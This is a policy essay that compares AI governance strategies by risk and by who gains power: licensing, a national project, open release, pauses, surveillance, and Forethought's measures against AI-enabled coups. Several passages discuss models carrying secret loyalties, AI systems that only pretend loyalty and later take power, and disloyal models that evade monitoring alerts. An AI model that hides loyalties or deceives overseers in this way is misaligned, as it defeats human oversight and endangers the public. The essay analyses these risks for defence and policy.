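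| Strategy | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Bad lock-in means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship. In Barnett and Scher's ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, replacing light regulation with a national project reduces the risk of misuse from high to low but raises the risk of lock-in from medium to high. They rate the risk of lock-in as medium even under the halt, perhaps because an authority able to stop AI development everywhere would itself be very powerful.

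More specific measures also shift power, as the next table shows.

| Measure | Who gains power | What could limit them |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for developers | Licensing officials and established developers | Narrow criteria and quick appeals |
| A single national project | Whoever directs it | Outside suppliers, the legislature and courts |
| Exclusive government access | The executive | Equal access for independent overseers |
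| Open release of models | Small groups, rival companies and foreign states | Delays and removal of dangerous knowledge |
| Pauses that bind only companies | State AI programmes | Inspections that cover those programmes |
| Surveillance against terrorism | Police and intelligence agencies | Warrants and protections that do not track people |

### Licences and a national project

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* defines a full American licensing system as one that would cover the hardware for making the most advanced models, the creation of those models and their release. Officials could therefore obstruct a developer they disliked at any of three points. Licences can also help the companies that hold them. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* draws on its writer's experience of American broadcasting and radio-spectrum licences,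 which created near-monopolies whose owners turned their wealth into political power.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that anyone with a full model has far more power than people who use it through a restricted service. Regulation that leaves full models with a few established companies would therefore give those companies an advantage over everyone else, including the governments trying to regulate them.

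Whether licensing makes officials or companies too powerful depends largely on how easily the government could replace a licence holder. A law could limit officials by fixing the licensing criteria in advance, requiring them to publish reasons for each refusal, and letting a court overturn a refusal within weeks. It could also forbid officials from making a licence conditional on the model following unlawful orders. Limiting the companies would require other measures, such as keeping licences cheap enough for new competitors.

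A single national project would be harder to check, because there might be nobody outside it with the skill to do so. Forethought points out that several projects of similar ability could use their models to monitor one another. With only one project, the people searching for secret loyalties would also be the ones who best understood how to hide them, and the AI systems helping them might also be disloyal. One hidden loyalty or security flaw could then affect every AI system the army used.

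A national project might still reduce racing between companies, spend more on safety and protect models better from theft, so Forethought does not rule one out. It advises against centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary, and in that case prefers a partnership with private companies to nationalisation. It also wants several organisations to sell access to the project's models, and the legislature, the courts and ideally allied countries to supervise the work. Allied supervision may be the hardest kind to get, since a government would probably start such a project partly to keep its technology secret.

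### Exclusive access and open release

Forethought distinguishes the risk that a dangerous ability will spread to terrorists or foreign enemies from the risk of a coup, which is very high if only one actor has the ability. Letting only the government use a model that could help people make weapons may therefore be less cautious than it looks. Giving a few independent bodies access might greatly reduce the risk of a coup without spreading the ability very far.

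Suppose that each independent body with access has a 1% chance of leaking the model and a 70% chance of exposing a plot by the executive. With one such body, 30% of plots go unnoticed. With five, about 0.2% (0.3⁵) go unnoticed, and the chance of a leak rises to about 5%. With a hundred, the chance of a leak is 63%, but hardly any more plots are exposed because five bodies already expose nearly all of them. The calculation assumes that the bodies act independently. If the president appointed the heads of all five, they might well all keep quiet.

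How many parties should have access also depends on what the model can do. Forethought wants several government bodies to oversee weapons research, but would not make that capability widely available. It would give powerful hacking tools first to people who protect critical systems. It would usually give the public access to AI that is good at political strategy, because such AI would be most dangerous if only one party had it.

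Open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, ends exclusive access. It also helps foreign dictatorships, which can remove the model's safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the least cautious group may decide for everyone. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one and publishing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Barnett and Scher doubt that better defences would solve this, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

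Open release might also protect citizens less than its supporters hope, because a person running one copy of a model at home could not match a government running a million. Still, journalists and opposition parties would benefit from a good model that nobody could take away. Developers could remove knowledge of dangerous biology from models and publish them after a delay, once defenders had prepared.

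### Pauses for companies and surveillance of citizens

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a LessWrong post, objects to pauses that apply to companies but not to governments. Its main example is the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. If companies stopped while a secret military programme continued, the lead could pass to an organisation much harder for outsiders to inspect. But the US military currently buys its best models from companies, so a pause for companies would slow the military too, unless the military hired their researchers.

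The post proposes that governments publish their alignment methods, which make AI systems do what their makers intend, and inspect one another's work as nuclear powers do. It argues that a country would lose almost nothing by publishing, because these methods mostly don't make models more capable. Publishing them would make a takeover by AI systems less likely, but the post overlooks that it might also make a coup more likely. 80,000 Hours notes that people who want to seize power may hesitate to use AI that could turn on them. Better alignment methods would remove that reason to hesitate.

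The pressure for surveillance could become very strong. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skills and equipment to create new pathogens, and think AI could multiply that number many times. Cotra adds that if drones could find and kill anyone anywhere, we might need AI surveillance and police drones to prevent assassinations.

Even a very accurate system would give the police a lot of discretion. Suppose that 100 people in a country of 300 million are planning a biological attack, and an AI system classifies 99% of people correctly. It would flag 99 of the plotters and about three million innocent people. The police couldn't investigate them all, so they would have to choose, and a ruler could tell them to start with political opponents. Requiring a warrant for each investigation would help if judges were independent.

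Some defences against terrorism don't require watching people. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend ultraviolet light, better protective equipment and testing wastewater for new diseases. These would make an attack less deadly without giving the police any information about people's opinions.

### Cotra's two proposals

Cotra worries about a company pulling far ahead of everyone else, and proposes two rules. Developers would have to let anyone buy access to any model they used internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training them to do something else. Cotra also considered keeping several companies evenly matched, but this would be hard to arrange, and a tighter race would leave each company less time for safety.

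The first rule would prevent a company from keeping its best AI to itself, but a company can have good reasons to do so. If the rule had been in force in April 2026, Anthropic could not have used Claude Mythos Preview while offering it only to selected organisations. It would have had to sell the model to potential hackers as well, or stop using it. Even under the rule, a company could keep much of its advantage by charging very high prices or holding on to most of the computing power. Governments might benefit most, because they could afford to use the model on a huge scale.

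Training models to obey the law raises the question of who interprets it. Forethought considers three answers and finds a problem with each:

- A model could follow what the authors of its rules really meant. But this gives the authors a lot of power, because they might have had intentions that nobody else could see in the text.
- It could follow the predicted judgement of a committee, such as a supreme court. But if every AI system deferred to the committee, its members could stage a coup. Courts cannot do this today, because soldiers would ignore a ruling that made the judges dictators.
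- It could judge for itself what a reasonable reading is. But it might then act on a loophole that no lawmaker had noticed.

Forethought does not choose between these approaches. It recommends testing models on an enormous number of difficult cases, including absurd ones, before relying on any of them. It also wants separate bans on acts that are legal but could enable a coup, possibly including inserting a secret loyalty.

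Both of Cotra's rules need a third party to check that companies comply. If the third party were a single government agency, it would learn a great deal about every leading model, and a president who controlled it could misuse that knowledge. Several inspectors, some answering to the legislature, would be safer.

### Forethought's measures against coups

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups proposes limits for both companies and governments. No one at a company, including the chief executive, should be able to train or alter a model alone. Different human teams would control different stages of the work, and several people would review all the code. Staff could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code that would change if anyone altered the weights. A fingerprint can reveal tampering after training, but not a secret loyalty added during training. To look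 for a secret loyalty, outside auditors would need access to the model's internal workings, its training data and ideally its training code.

Companies would log how people used their models, including for internal research. They would also set their AI systems to alert independent outsiders if anyone asked for help with a coup. Such alerts could expose a plot that no human employee knew about, though a model with a secret loyalty might not send them.

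For governments, the most important rule is that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. They could put each small group of autonomous weapons under a different human officer. They could also require several officials to approve orders to a large group and let a court veto unlawful ones. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on citizens at home, so that only human soldiers could deal with an uprising.

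The army should also buy its AI from several suppliers. This works only if the suppliers don't all use the same developer's AI to design their weapons, since that developer could corrupt every supplier's weapons. It is also hard to say how much force is too much for one person or supplier to control. Some coups have needed only a few battalions, so a disloyal supplier that provided just a quarter of the army's drones might still be a threat.

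A leader who wanted to seize power would try to remove these limits. Forethought replied in 2025 that a government cannot change some of them on its own, such as the terms of a contract with an AI company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 suggests that this protection is fairly weak when a government can switch suppliers.

Forethought argues more convincingly that many leaders are opportunists. A president who would never build a disloyal army might still use one that already existed. In that case, even safeguards that a determined leader could remove would prevent some coups. Powerful people also have a selfish reason to support these safeguards now, because most of them would lose out if somebody else seized power.

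### Is regulation itself unsafe?

Some critics of AI regulation agree that governments are dangerous, and conclude that they should have as little to do with AI as possible. Their argument has four steps:

1. Politicians answer to today's voters in their own country, so they give little weight to harms that would happen abroad or decades later.
2. They gain from having better weapons than their rivals.
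3. They will therefore exempt their own armed forces from the rules they impose on companies.
4. So regulation will slow down peaceful uses of AI while the most dangerous uses continue.

Nuclear technology is the usual example. The United States regulated civilian power stations strictly but built an arsenal of more than 30,000 warheads. The critics add that campaigners can't control how a law is used after it passes. Environmentalists supported the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, but its requirements now delay many clean-energy projects.

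The third step is often right. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But such exemptions are a reason to extend the rules to governments, not to drop them for companies. Strict rules for power stations did not cause the nuclear arms race. The United States had used atomic bombs before it had any civilian reactors to regulate, and it would presumably have kept building bombs under laxer reactor rules. Governments can also agree to limit their own weapons. The American stockpile has fallen to fewer than 4,000 warheads, partly because of treaties that allowed inspections.

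If governments left developers unregulated, the armed forces could still buy AI, and the developers' own power would go unchecked. If one developer got thirty months ahead of its rivals, the government would have no inspectors to notice and no legal procedure for intervening. Officials might then nationalise it in a hurry, probably with fewer safeguards than a law passed years earlier would have provided.

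### What a state-centred account can miss

People who focus on the threat from rulers may assume too readily that AI will obey those rulers. Koçak and colleagues found eight podcast speakers who argued that AI is a tool without a will of its own, so the real danger is human misuse rather than autonomous AI. But both dangers can occur together. Forethought points out that a leader might stage a successful coup with AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, and later lose power to them. Laws about who may command an army's drones therefore help only if the drones follow commands.

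Power may also shift to AI systems without any ruler being responsible. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes how companies and governments could hand one decision after another to AI systems because those that refused would lose to their competitors. The systems might pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of people's wellbeing. Monitoring for purges and cancelled elections would not detect this.

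Finally, weak states can be as dangerous as strong ones. Bales suggests that AI could increase inequality and unrest, while frequent cyberattacks could use up a government's time and money, much as Covid overloaded hospitals. The government might then be unable to contain an engineered disease. It might also be unable to stop armed groups from killing people, as the authorities in Punjab were in 1947. Bales also notes that plotters could take advantage of the disorder to stage a coup and then use AI to control the population, replacing a weak state with a strong one. Measures that weaken a government to prevent tyranny could therefore make a coup easier.
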